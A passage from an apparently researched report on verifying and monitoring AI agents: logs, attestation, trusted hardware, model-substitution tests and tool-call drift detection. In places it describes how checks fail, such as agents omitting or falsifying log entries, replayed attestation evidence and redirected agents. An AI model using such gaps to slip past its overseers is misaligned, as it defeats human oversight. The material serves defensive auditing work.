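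Separate identities don't help when the agent uses a permitted query for a forbidden purpose. When the invoice agent looks up a supplier's bank details, it may be checking an invoice, or it may be following a hostile instruction to collect and email bank details. The log entry is the same in both cases. The log could include a field for the purpose, but the agent would have to fill it in, and an agent following hostile instructions may give a false one. Patterns can help a little. For example, 400 lookups on a day with 200 invoices would be worth investigating. For a single lookup, the investigator has to find out what the agent did next by combining the ledger's log with the mail provider's.

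A tool run by an outside operator adds two further problems. The invoice agent's mail tool sends from the accounts mailbox, so the company can check the mail provider's log. If the operator switched to sending from its own account, the messages would not appear there. The log may also record activity that wasn't the agent's. Parkinson and colleagues point out that a tool server can use the full scope of the credentials it holds, so if the log shows that the accounts mailbox was read, the operator may have read it rather than the agent.

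AWS has a partial solution for outside companies that work inside a customer's account under temporary delegated access. CloudTrail adds the outside company's account number to each log entry. The log covers only what the company does in the customer's account, so if the company copies ledger data to its own systems, the log shows the copying but not what happens to the data afterwards.

### Logs that reveal alteration

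An access log is safe from tampering by the agent only if the agent has no permission to change it. Yeboah-Duako and Datta found that 12 of the applications they studied had permissions of the kind that let a program switch off logging or delete alarms, and that none of the 12 needed those permissions.

Hashes can reveal changes to old log entries. In the simplest design, each entry includes a hash of the one before it. If someone edits entry 40, its new hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 41. Someone else has to keep a copy of a recent hash, or the editor can recalculate all the later hashes to hide the change.

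*Context Lineage Assurance for Non-Human Identities in Critical Multi-Agent Systems* (Malkapuram, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more efficient log design for agents, called a Merkle tree. The log hashes every event, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains, which it signs. To prove that a log of a million events includes a particular one, it needs to supply only about 20 hashes, from which anyone can recalculate the signed hash. A second kind of proof shows that today's log begins with the whole of yesterday's, so nobody has changed or removed an old entry.

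Neither proof shows that every event went into the log. The agent writes and signs its own events, so if it approves an invoice, the paper's sample event, and submits nothing to the log, every proof still works. The paper's claim that agents can't fabricate evidence without detection is too strong, because an agent can sign a false event. The design offers some protection against omissions, since the next agent in the chain asks for proof of the earlier steps and refuses to continue without it. This check doesn't cover a final step, such as an email to a stranger, because no agent follows it.

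AWS's integrity check likewise can't detect events that CloudTrail never recorded, because it only shows whether log files have changed since CloudTrail delivered them. If somebody switched off the company's own log, AWS's separate 90-day history would still include management events. That history doesn't include data events, so any ledger queries made while the log was off would be missing from both.

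To find omissions, the company needs a second count from a different source. If the accounting system holds 212 payment drafts and its log has 209 entries for creating them, three entries are missing. Under a stricter approach, the accounting system writes the log entry first and refuses to create the draft if the write fails. This makes omissions much less likely, but nobody can draft payments while the log is down.

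### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires logging for high-risk AI systems. These include systems for screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness. An agent that processes a company's supplier invoices would probably not count as high-risk.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring once the system is on the market, and let the organisation using the system monitor its operation. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26 requires organisations using the system to do the same with the logs they control.

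These duties would have applied from 2 August 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, the date is 2 August 2028.

Article 12 concerns events rather than configuration. Some changes to an agent would count as events, because the log has to help identify substantial modifications, but the article doesn't require a list of the agent's components at each run. Article 11 and Annex IV cover configuration. They require the provider to write technical documentation before selling the system and to keep it up to date. The documentation covers software versions and the changes the provider makes over the system's lifetime, and Article 18 requires the provider to keep it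 for ten years.

This documentation is closer to a record of the approved configuration than of the running one. A company using an agent to screen job applicants could apparently meet all these duties and still be unable to tell which tools, memory notes and permissions the agent had on a given day. The Act also requires logs from the AI system itself, which are telemetry. It doesn't separately require access logs from the databases and mail services the agent uses, so a company that wants those has to switch them on or negotiate for them.

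## Attestation of the running configuration

The ledger's access log entry for a query by the role "invoice-agent" identifies the credential, but not the software that used it. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out that an agent can present valid identity credentials while it uses a compromised model or runs on a machine that somebody has tampered with. Attestation addresses this gap with signed evidence about what a machine has loaded, which another party checks.

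### Three claims that share a name

Vendors and researchers use the word "attestation" for three quite different claims, and each asks the reader to trust somebody else.

In its loosest sense, attestation means that an organisation signs a statement about itself. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes a working system of this kind for tool servers. The operator publishes a short signed document on its server, giving the server's name, publisher and version and the most sensitive class of data it may handle. Before the agent calls any tool, the customer's software checks the signature against a list of keys it already trusts and checks that the signer has authority to vouch for that class of data. The signed fields don't include a hash of the server's code or a date of issue, so if the operator of the invoice agent's mail tool replaced the code, the existing statement would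 still pass. Metere leaves expiry and revocation of individual statements to future work. Google's Gmail tool server publishes no such statement, so for that server the system relies on a list of permitted tools that the customer draws up.

A second kind of signature concerns where software came from. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) describes the usual arrangement for tool packages, in which the publisher signs each release and the customer's software stores the publisher's key and verifies every later release against it. A release that contains a hidden routine or a compromised dependency still passes if it is signed with that key. The impostor behind postmark-mcp could have signed all 16 versions with one key, and the malicious one would have passed. A signed record from the build system would have been more useful, because it can identify the source code repository a package came from.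 A customer who checked the record could have noticed that the repository wasn't Postmark's.

*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) explains that these signatures tie a package to its publisher before it runs, but don't guarantee that a later output came from that package.

In the third use, hardware signs a measurement, which is a hash of the software a machine has loaded. Only this use concerns the running configuration.

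| Who signs | What the signature supports | Whom the reader has to trust | Would it reveal new code on the mail tool's server? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An organisation | Its own description of the server | The organisation | Only if the organisation updates its description |
| A publisher or build system | The origin of a package | The publisher, or whoever runs the build system | No, because it doesn't show which package is running |
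| Hardware | What the machine loaded | The chip's manufacturer, and whoever has physical control of the machine | Yes, if the server supports attestation and measures the new code |

The second and third claims complement each other. A measurement gives the hash of the running software, and a build record can then show where software with that hash came from.

### Remote attestation, step by step

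The standard vocabulary comes from Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, published the document in January 2023 as RFC 9334. It defines these roles:

- The **attester** is the machine that produces evidence about itself, here the one running the invoice agent's harness.
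- The **verifier** appraises that evidence. The company's security team might run it.
- The **relying party** acts on the verifier's result. Here it could be the accounting system.
- The **reference value provider** supplies the measurements that the verifier should expect.
- The **endorser**, usually the manufacturer, vouches for the hardware's ability to produce honest evidence.

The procedure then has five steps.

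1. **Measure.** Each layer of software hashes the next one before starting it. Code in read-only memory hashes the bootloader, the bootloader hashes the core of the operating system, and that can hash the harness. Many machines keep the results in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with registers that software can extend but not overwrite. The rule is new value = H(old value ‖ measurement), where H is a hash function and ‖ means "followed by". The final value therefore depends on every item measured and on their order.
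2. **Challenge.** The verifier sends a nonce, which is a fresh random number.
3. **Sign.** The hardware signs the measurements together with the nonce, using a key that the agent's software can't read.
4. **Appraise.** The verifier checks that the manufacturer endorses the key, that the signature is valid, that the nonce is the one it sent, and that the measurements match the reference values.
5. **Decide.** The verifier signs its result. The accounting system applies its own rules to that result, and opens the ledger or refuses.

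Without the nonce, someone could record good evidence, change the agent and then replay the recording. Verifiers don't always check it. In *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures*, an individual's IETF draft, Sokolov (2026) reports running the open-source verifier Veraison with a TPM simulated in software. Veraison accepted evidence from the approved state and rejected evidence with a different measurement or a single altered byte. But its unmodified scheme for TPM evidence never compared the returned nonce with the one it had sent, so correctly signed old evidence could have passed, though Sokolov didn't submit any. The scheme is a community reference rather than a production service, but a company buying a verifier should probably test whether it rejects old evidence.

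The evidence also has to come from the machine at the other end of the connection. Otherwise, an altered agent could forward the verifier's challenge to an unaltered machine and pass off the reply as its own. One defence is to include the public key for the encrypted connection in the signed evidence, so that the evidence applies only to the machine holding the matching secret key.

Someone who controls the underlying machine could still change the agent after the measurement. A trusted execution environment (TEE) protects against this. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) defines a TEE as a region isolated by the processor, whose code and data even the operating system and the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) cannot access. The processor hashes the region's initial contents and signs the hash. A confidential virtual machine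 is a TEE large enough to hold a complete operating system. With a TEE, a company that rents its servers no longer has to trust the cloud company's staff or software with the agent's memory.

### The invoice agent's ten components

Suppose the invoice company runs the harness in a confidential virtual machine. The company builds an image, a file with everything the machine needs at launch, and includes in it the prompt file, the code of the three local tools and the mail rule.

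| Component | Does the launch measurement cover it? | What stays outside |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Yes, as a file | Text that the harness adds later |
| Tool: read invoices | Yes, its code | The invoices |
| Tool: search the ledger | Yes, its code | The ledger system |
| Tool: draft payments | Yes, its code | The accounting system |
| Mail rule | Yes, as a file | A suspension while the agent runs |
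| Hosted model | No | Weights, settings and servers |
| Tool: send mail | No | The code on the operator's server |
| Memory store | No | Every note the agent reads |
| Accounting credential | No | Permissions, which the accounting system holds |
| Mail credential | No | Permissions, which the mail provider holds |

The measurement covers five of the ten components, and the company could already inspect all five directly, so attestation doesn't let it observe any additional components. It does show that the machine loaded the approved files, not just that they exist in a folder. It also lets an outsider, such as the company's bank, check this without an account on the machine.

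Attestation helps most with the mail rule. If the agent sends no mail on a given day, its trace does not show whether the rule is on. A measurement of both the rule file and the harness code that enforces it still shows that the rule was in place at launch. The other sources seldom provide such direct evidence about a guardrail.

A measurement covers a file only if somebody sets up the machine to include it, and designs that protect trade secrets often leave files out on purpose. In *AgenTEE* (2026), by Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, each virtual machine starts from a public image. The owner checks the launch measurement, then sends in the private components, such as the model, the prompt or the agent's code. Two machines could therefore have identical launch measurements but different prompts, and a customer can't learn from the measurement what the owner sent.

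#### The hosted model and the mail tool

When a model runs on somebody else's servers, the easy ways to identify it rely on what others report. *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, Morand and Liu, 2026), another individual IETF draft, proposes that an agent report an identifier for such a model, which the verifier can match against an endorsement from the provider.

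Grigor and colleagues use cryptographic proofs, which they call Web Proofs, to show that a reply came from a particular service over an encrypted connection. The service doesn't have to change to support them. The proofs protect against a dishonest agent operator who invents or edits the model's answers, but users still have to trust the service itself. During Anthropic's faults in August 2025, a misrouted request would still have produced a valid proof, because the answer did come from Anthropic.

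Hardware can provide evidence about a model only if the model runs on it. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a system that runs models on graphics processors with protected memory. Omega combines hashes of the agent's image, the model, any adapter (a small add-on that adjusts the model) and the prompt into one attested identity. A company could use such a system with an open model, but the provider of a closed model would have to agree to place its weights there or offer the equivalent itself. *AI Identity* (2026) mentions SVIP, a method that focuses on the output rather than the machine and attests that a specific model produced a specific answer.

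The same is true of the mail tool. *MCP-38* (2026) notes that the Model Context Protocol gives applications no built-in way to verify that a tool's code or description is unchanged since approval. The operator would have to run the tool's server in a TEE, and the application would need a verifier that knew which measurement to expect. If the attested server passed messages to a second server, the company would need evidence about the second server too.

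### From measurement to use

If an agent passes its check at 9:00 and drafts a payment at 9:07, the evidence doesn't cover what happened in between. Programmers call this problem "time of check to time of use". Birkholz and colleagues accept that this race condition is always possible, since the machine might change immediately after producing its evidence. The aim is to make the interval short enough for the relying party to tolerate.

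Requesting evidence more often has limited value, because a fresh nonce proves only that the signature is new. The measurements it covers may be old. If the company launches its agent on Monday and requests evidence every hour, each reply may contain Monday's launch measurement with a new signature. The hourly check would detect a restart from a different image, but not that an administrator had suspended the mail rule through a setting in the running harness or that an attacker had changed the prompt in memory.

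To narrow the gap, the machine has to measure again. For example, it could hash the prompt, the rule file and each tool every time the harness loads them, and add each hash to a TPM register. This would catch a ten-minute suspension of the mail rule, which ordinary polling can easily miss, if suspending the rule means loading a different rule file. The register records that load, and nobody can remove the record by loading the old file again, because every addition changes the value further. The next check reveals the suspension even if it ended long before. Restarting the machine resets the register, although the company can notice a restart. A change that loads no file, such as an attack on the program's memory, would not affect the register.

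*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a simulation that compares the model, the approved tools and a hash of the prompt with the approved values just before each call to the agent's model. The interval between check and call is about as short as it could be. But the check is unsigned and runs in the same process as the software that enforces the rules, so an attacker who took over that process could presumably falsify the check too. The system also doesn't recheck agents in other organisations that a request reaches later.

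#### Tying credentials to a measurement

A failed attestation check only raises an alarm unless access to something depends on passing it. Birkholz and colleagues describe services that release a secret, such as the key to an encrypted model, only after the requesting machine passes attestation. The invoice company could keep its accounting credential in such a service. If somebody launched an altered image, the service would withhold the credential and the altered agent couldn't open the ledger. Ledger access would then not be part of the agent's exercisable capability, whereas with an alert alone it would remain available until somebody read the alert.

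The credential's lifetime limits how long an altered agent can keep its access, provided the measurement detects the change. If the agent has to pass attestation again every 15 minutes to renew the credential, it keeps access for at most 15 minutes after the change, and for seven and a half on average if the change comes at a random moment. If the credential lasts a day, the maximum is 24 hours.

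Renewal can't catch a change that the measurement misses. The arrangement also fails if a second copy of the credential exists, such as in a configuration file on a developer's laptop. If the verifier breaks down, the agent stops processing invoices, so the company would need another way to pay its suppliers until the verifier is fixed. If that backup released the credential without a check, an attacker would have a reason to break the verifier.

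### Drafts for attesting agents

The IETF has a general format for signed attestation claims, the Entity Attestation Token, but the format defines no claims specifically for AI. Several people have proposed additions in the individual drafts described below, which the IETF has not adopted as standards.

*Capability Attestation Extensions for the Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Huang, 2025) proposed claims about an agent's functional, reasoning and operational capabilities. That version was set to expire on 15 December 2025. Messous and colleagues wanted claims that a verifier could measure, rather than abstract capabilities. Their February 2026 version, set to expire on 27 August, includes hashes of the model's weights and of the policy on its inputs. It can also nest claims, so one token can describe a platform, the agents on it and the models each agent uses.

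But the same draft has text fields for the agent's high-level functions and the services it may call. If the invoice agent's token listed only the ledger as a permitted service, the signature would show that somebody had put the ledger on the list. It would be evidence of what the agent could do only if the measured code also enforced the list. Otherwise, a capability claim is the first kind of attestation, an organisation's statement about itself, with a hardware signature added. The draft also recommends hashing the model's file rather than the copy in memory, so the hash would still match if the model were altered after loading.

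The other two drafts concern records of activity. IETF's *Verifiable ACRs* (2026) defines a signed format for an agent's conversations and tool calls that can serve as attestation evidence. Sokolov's draft (version dated 31 August 2026, expires March 2027) links the record of a single action to evidence about the machine that performed it. In the draft's example, a person lets an agent pay one named supplier up to a fixed amount. The record contains hashes of the permission, the payment instruction and the result, plus a reference to evidence about the machine from the same period.

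For the invoice agent, such a record could connect a payment draft with the configuration that produced it, which neither traces nor access logs do reliably. Sokolov cautions that the agent's software still writes the record, so any payment in it is reported rather than observed. The company would have to compare the record with the accounting system's own log.

*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes AEGIS, a system for agents on supercomputers. AEGIS attests whether an agent's observed actions fit the authorised job. This evidence is further removed from the configuration, but it might expose an approved agent that a hostile document has redirected. It doesn't cover abilities the agent hasn't used.

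### What prototypes cost

Researchers have measured the cost of several designs, though on different hardware and tasks, so the figures don't form a ranking.

| Prototype | What it protects or proves | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| AgenTEE (Abdollahi and colleagues) | Agent, model and outside applications, each in its own virtual machine | Less than 5.15% more running time |
| Omega (Bodea and colleagues) | Many agents and a model in one virtual machine | Performance on a par with unprotected deployment |
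| Proof-of-guardrail (Jin and colleagues) | That a named guardrail ran before an answer | 25% to 38% more time per step, plus about 0.1 seconds per attestation |
| Web Proofs (Grigor and colleagues) | That a reply came from a given service | Typically up to three times as long as a direct call |

AgenTEE is for agents that run on phones and similar devices. It relies on new Arm processor features that no commercial chip yet offered, so Abdollahi and colleagues used a prototype of them on an inexpensive development board. They warn that the prototype can't show exactly how fast future hardware will run.

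Bodea and colleagues explain why giving every agent its own confidential virtual machine is impractical in a data centre. Each machine took about 18 seconds to start. If the invoice agent handed 40 invoices to 40 child agents, starting their machines one after another would take 12 minutes. Omega puts many agents in a single machine, each in its own sandbox, and uses the processor's privilege levels to protect the software that supervises them. It also measures the parts that rarely change, such as the hardware and the runtime, in advance, so a new report needs to cover only the agent's changing parts. Omega assumes that a validated component keeps behaving as measured, and doesn't defend against a later compromise.

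*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026), by Jin, Duan and colleagues, addresses the problem that a company can advertise a safety check without running it. A public program containing the guardrail starts inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), and the hardware measures it. The developer's private agent loads afterwards and is not measured, but it communicates with the outside world through the public program. For each answer, the hardware signs the program's measurement and a hash of the question and the answer. A user can check the signature in about five milliseconds without seeing the private agent.

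The check detected the tampering in every trial: 10 in which a line of the guardrail was changed, 100 in which a byte of the signed evidence was changed, and 100 in which the answer was changed. The reported average delay of 34% matches the two measurements from the content-safety test, but the average of all four measurements in the paper is about 30%. Cost may be the bigger obstacle for small developers, since the protected server cost $0.192 an hour, about 18 times as much as a typical unprotected server suitable for the agent.

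### A deployed system: Private Cloud Compute

Apple uses remote attestation on a much larger scale. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the cloud service that handles AI requests from iPhones, iPads and Macs when they need a larger model. In its 2024 announcement, quoted by Willison, Apple said that a user's device will send data only to servers that can attest to running publicly listed software. Apple also promised to publish the software image of every production build and to record each release in a log that permits additions but no changes.

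The user's device therefore acts as both verifier and relying party, and the public log supplies its reference values. If Apple installed an unlisted build on a server, devices should refuse to send that server any data. If Apple listed a build that copied users' data, devices would accept it, but the copying code would be in a public file that any researcher could find.

Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* lists what outsiders can do with its research tools:

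- inspect the list of releases and check that the log is consistent
- download the compiled programs for each release
- start a release in a virtual machine on their own Mac and send requests to demonstration models
- modify and debug the software to study it more closely

These tools give researchers a good view of the software, but not of a live server. The evidence that a particular server runs a particular release comes from hardware that Apple designed, in a service that Apple runs, and Apple also supplies the reference values. In RFC 9334's terms, Apple is the endorser, the operator of the attester and the reference value provider. This still gives outsiders much more assurance than a promise would, because Apple would have to subvert its own hardware to cheat without leaving evidence in the log.

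Private Cloud Compute runs models, not a customer's agent with its tools and credentials. If the invoice company's model provider offered a similar service, it would cover the first uncovered row of the component table but not the other four.

### What a matching measurement leaves open

A matching measurement doesn't show that a configuration is safe, because the approved image may itself contain a mistake, such as an unintended fifth tool. Jin and colleagues report that Llama Guard 3, one of their guardrails, caught only 54% of the unsafe content in a test. A user could therefore receive a valid proof that the guardrail had run, along with an answer it should have stopped. A dishonest developer could also study the public guardrail to find answers that get past it. The researchers say that nobody should advertise the proof as a proof of safety.

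Even then, the proof has some value because it rules out that the developer switched the guardrail off. That leaves the better-defined question of how good the guardrail is, which anyone can test because its code is public.

Frequent updates cause a more practical difficulty, because every approved change needs a new reference value. Suppose each of the invoice agent's five measured components has two approved versions during a gradual upgrade. If the machine produces one hash for everything, the verifier might need 2⁵ = 32 acceptable values. With a separate hash for each component, ten are enough. But the verifier would then accept every mixture of versions, including mixtures that no reviewer considered, which are the source of compositional drift. A short list of complete, reviewed configurations is safer but makes the upgrade more rigid.

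If the company leaves last year's version on its list of reference values, an attacker can reinstall that version, with its known flaws, and pass attestation. If the company removes the value too soon, machines that haven't been upgraded will fail. An IETF working group is developing a common format for publishing reference values, according to IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*. The format would make updates easier to distribute, but someone would still have to decide which values belong on the list.

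No list can stay current for parts that change constantly. Sokolov had this problem because each new action record changed the register's value. The draft solves it by approving only the starting state and having the machine log what it measures afterwards. The verifier replays the log from the approved state and compares the result with the signed register. If someone has omitted, reordered or replaced an entry, the values won't match. The same method could cover the invoice agent's memory if the harness measured each note before giving it to the model. The company would then have strong evidence of which notes the model received last Tuesday and could look for the one about new bank details, though the verifier couldn't judge whether a note was harmless.

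Providers may also refuse to reveal what a hash stands for. Suppose the mail tool's operator attests its server but keeps the code secret. The company can't tell whether the code makes hidden copies, so any estimate of what the agent could do has to treat the tool as it did before the attestation. But the company can still tell when the hash changes, which is enough to detect component drift. If it needs to know more, an independent inspector could read the code in confidence and sign the matching reference value. The operator could also follow Jin and colleagues by publishing a measured wrapper around private code, provided the private part can't break out of the wrapper. They suggest limiting the private part to prompts that can't execute anything.

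Hardware guarantees also depend on who has physical access to the hardware. In 2025, researchers showed that people with physical access to a server could undermine some of the TEE protections in Intel and AMD processors. SecurityWeek reported that both manufacturers replied that their products are not meant to prevent attacks of this kind, and Intel states the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025). Birkholz and colleagues had already observed that an owner might reasonably trust a device on its own premises but not the same device in someone else's hands. If the invoice company rents its confidential virtual machine, it still relies on the cloud company to control who enters the data centre.

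## Inferring hidden changes from behaviour

If the model provider and the mail tool's operator offer no attestation, the invoice company can still look for changes by checking whether each component behaves as it used to. In active probing, the company sends inputs of its own choosing, such as the same 25 questions every week, and compares the replies. In passive monitoring, it watches the agent's ordinary work for changes, such as in how often the agent sends mail.

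Probes keep the input fixed, so new suppliers or a busy month-end can't explain a change in the replies, but they cover only the inputs that the company thought to send. Passive monitoring covers the agent's real work, but a change there can have many causes. If the invoice agent starts sending twice as many emails, the model may have changed, or a large supplier may have stopped printing order numbers on its invoices. To find out, the company could rerun last month's invoices in a test copy of today's agent. If the agent handles them as it did last month, the new invoices are the more likely cause.

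Even an unchanged model can give different replies to the same question, so any comparison with either method needs an estimate of how much the replies would differ by chance alone.

### A test of model identity, step by step

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated this as the standard statistical problem of testing whether two samples come from the same distribution. Their test has four steps.

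1. **Collect replies.** Send a set of prompts to a trusted reference and to the live service, with the same settings. The main experiments used 25 passages from Wikipedia for the model to continue, with an average of ten replies per prompt from each side.
2. **Measure similarity.** For any two replies to the same prompt, count the positions at which they have the same token (a word or part of a word).
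3. **Compute a distance.** Let a be the average similarity between two reference replies, b the average between two live replies, and c the average between a reference reply and a live one. The distance is a + b − 2c, an estimate of what statisticians call the maximum mean discrepancy. It is large when replies resemble others from their own side more than those from the other side.
4. **Compare with chance.** Shuffle all the replies, deal them into two new groups and recompute the distance. After many shuffles, the p-value is the share that gave a distance at least as large as the real one.

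Suppose a prompt asks for a colour and every reply is one word. The reference gives red, red, red and blue, and the live service gives blue, blue, blue and red. Half the pairs within each group match, and 6 of the 16 pairs across the groups match, so the distance is 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.375 = 0.25. There are 70 ways to divide the eight replies into two groups of four, and 34 of them give a distance of at least 0.25. The p-value is 34/70, or about 49%, so the apparent switch from red to blue is no evidence of a change. If the reference had given only red and the live service only blue, the p-value would have been 2/70, or about 3%.

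For an open model, the reference can be a copy that the tester runs from the published weights. The invoice company uses a closed model, so its reference would have to be the same service at an earlier date. The test could then detect a change since that date, but it could not show whether the company had the right model to begin with.

Gao and colleagues set the test to raise a false alarm 5% of the time and measured its power, the share of real changes it detects. The changes were watermarking and several kinds of quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save money. Median power was 77.4%. The test was much weaker at detecting the mildest kind of quantization, which halves the precision from 32 bits to 16. It is also inherently unable to detect some changes, because it compares replies position by position. For example, it would miss a change to which words occur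 together if each word remained as common as before at each position.

In summer 2024, the researchers tested 31 commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models, for less than $1 per test. Eleven services produced outputs that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. The outputs of one provider's version of a small Llama model differed from the original's about as much as those of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model.

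### When the provider is trying to save money

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested methods for detecting from a model's behaviour that a provider has secretly substituted a cheaper one. Classifiers trained to recognise a model's style scored about 50% when distinguishing original models from quantized copies, no better than guessing. When asked what it was, a model gave its family name at best, and a system prompt telling it to call itself LLaMA usually prevented even that. Benchmarks didn't help much either. On one general-knowledge benchmark, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 78.2% and its quantized copy 77.8%.

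Gao and colleagues' test also did worse here, with less than 20% power to detect quantization on smaller models. The difference from the earlier median of 77.4% is hard to explain, since both studies used 25 Wikipedia prompts and replies of up to 50 tokens. Power evidently depends heavily on the model and the kind of quantization, so a company shouldn't assume that a published figure applies to its own service. The test worked better on larger models, but when the provider sent only 20% of requests to the substitute, the detection rate was no higher than the false-alarm rate. Anthropic's routing fault of August 2025 at first affected a far smaller share of requests than that.

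A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Cai and colleagues found that the probabilities a model assigns to each token give much stronger evidence than its text. But few providers reveal these probabilities in full, and the tester needs a copy of the genuine model for comparison. The rank-based uniformity test, which *DiFR* (2025) describes, also needs such a copy. For each prompt, it draws one reply from the service and typically 100 from the local copy.

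### Cheaper and more sensitive tests

Researchers have since made these tests far cheaper. At temperature zero, a setting at which a model should always choose the most likely next token, most prompts produce the same first token every time. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) search for the exceptions, prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied and the replies alternate between them. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and the replies stop alternating.

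The B3IT method uses five such prompts. It collects 50 replies to each as a reference, then three to each at every later check. If two tokens are equally likely, all three replies will match by chance a quarter of the time, so a match on one prompt is weak evidence of a change. If the replies are independent, all five prompts would produce matches by chance only about once in a thousand checks.

On models with known modifications, B3IT scored 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The best earlier method that used only text scored 0.61 at the same cost. The researchers then monitored 53 live services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. A public changelog confirms one of these changes, in which Together AI redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion. The method can't be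 used on every service, because a search of 131 found suitable prompts on only 73% to 78%.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, which checks a service every few hours and accumulates evidence across checks. In controlled trials, it detected a new model family, a new version, new serving software and quantization at the next check. It took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

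The newest test, from October 2026, asks a model to pick a letter, number or colour from a short list. Models pick some options more often than others, and these patterns differ between models. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the choices of 16 recent models in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* and tested all 240 ways of substituting one for another. For the four models they analysed in detail, the test gave the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time. In simulations, it could also estimate what share of requests a dishonest reseller was diverting, with a typical error of about six percentage points when the true share was half. But the experiment did not test replacing a model with a quantized copy of itself, which Cai and colleagues' classifiers failed to detect.

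| Test | Requests per check | Reported cost | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing (Gao and colleagues) | About 250 | Under $1 per check | Mild quantization; occasional substitution |
| B3IT (Chauvin and colleagues) | 15 | About $0.52 a year per live service, checked hourly | No suitable prompts on about a quarter of services |
| Stability Monitor (Leshin and colleagues) | 800 | Not stated | Slow to detect a small temperature change |
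| Choices from a list (Miao and colleagues) | 250 | $0.003 to $0.048 per check | Reacts to changes in settings as well as in the model |

The invoice company could test its model daily for about $18 a year at the highest of Miao and colleagues' prices. False alarms would cost it more, since a daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate produces about 18 of them a year. One way to reduce them is to accumulate evidence before declaring a change, as Stability Monitor does.

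### What an alarm means

A positive result shows that the replies have changed, but not why. Miao and colleagues kept the model the same and altered its settings in 26 ways. Instructions to answer directly, to use lowercase or to reply in a standard data format made the test reject DeepSeek's model in at least 99 of 100 trials. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, even neutral system prompts and shorter output limits caused rejections in up to 31% of trials. Some much larger changes to the settings never triggered a rejection for Claude or DeepSeek, so the rejection rate is a poor guide to the importance of a change.

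A change of hardware can have the same effect. In December 2025, Stability Monitor flagged a change in a model served by Parasail, and the company confirmed that it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. Nearly every November check of the same model at another host had raised an alarm. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) notes that most identity tests are built to distinguish one model from another, but a service's behaviour can vary even when its provider considers the model unchanged.

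The invoice company would therefore treat an alarm as a reason to ask the provider what changed, and perhaps to rerun its own tests on old invoices. An alarm wouldn't justify accusing the provider of fraud.

### Watching the tools an agent calls

Passive monitoring usually starts from the agent's tool calls, which the traces already record. A common measure of change is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If q(k) is the share of calls that went to tool k in a baseline period, and p(k) is its share recently, the divergence in bits is:

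D(p‖q) = Σₖ p(k) log₂(p(k)/q(k))

It is zero when the shares are identical and grows as they diverge. Suppose the invoice agent's last 200 calls include 30 emails, compared with the 10 expected from the baseline.

| Tool | Baseline share q | Recent share p | p log₂(p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoices | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Search the ledger | 40% | 30% | −0.125 |
| Draft payments | 15% | 15% | 0 |
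| Send mail | 5% | 15% | 0.238 |
| Total | | | 0.113 |

Whether 0.113 bits is a large divergence depends on how much divergence chance alone would produce. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, April 2026) presents RiskGate, a monitoring system that sets its alarm threshold by simulation. It draws 5,000 random windows of 200 calls from the baseline shares, computes the divergence of each, and sets the threshold at a value that only 0.5% of them exceed. For the invoice agent's baseline, the threshold is roughly 0.05 bits, so 0.113 would raise an alarm. The alarm means that the mix of calls has changed by more than chance would explain, but it can't distinguish a new model from a supplier that has stopped printing order numbers.

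The formula also handles new tools awkwardly. If the agent calls a tool that was absent from the baseline, q is zero and the divergence is infinite. RiskGate avoids this by adding small artificial counts to the baseline. But if the baseline contains 1,000 real calls plus one artificial call to a fifth tool, and the agent then uses that tool twice in 200 calls, the divergence is only about 0.02 bits, below the threshold. A simple rule that flags any tool missing from the manifest would catch the first call.

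#### What RiskGate measured

Marín and Chaudhary state that they measured no detection rates, false-alarm rates or delays. They provide working software, a theory and two worked examples with assumed numbers. In one example, an attacker attempts five transfers of $4,800 to the same account, each just below a $5,000 limit that requires a second approval. The divergence is about 0.002 bits, against a threshold of 0.085, so the drift measure misses the attack, as Marín and Chaudhary acknowledge. The measure counts calls by tool, so it can't detect a change in amounts or recipients. A separate rule about repeated transfers stops the fifth payment.

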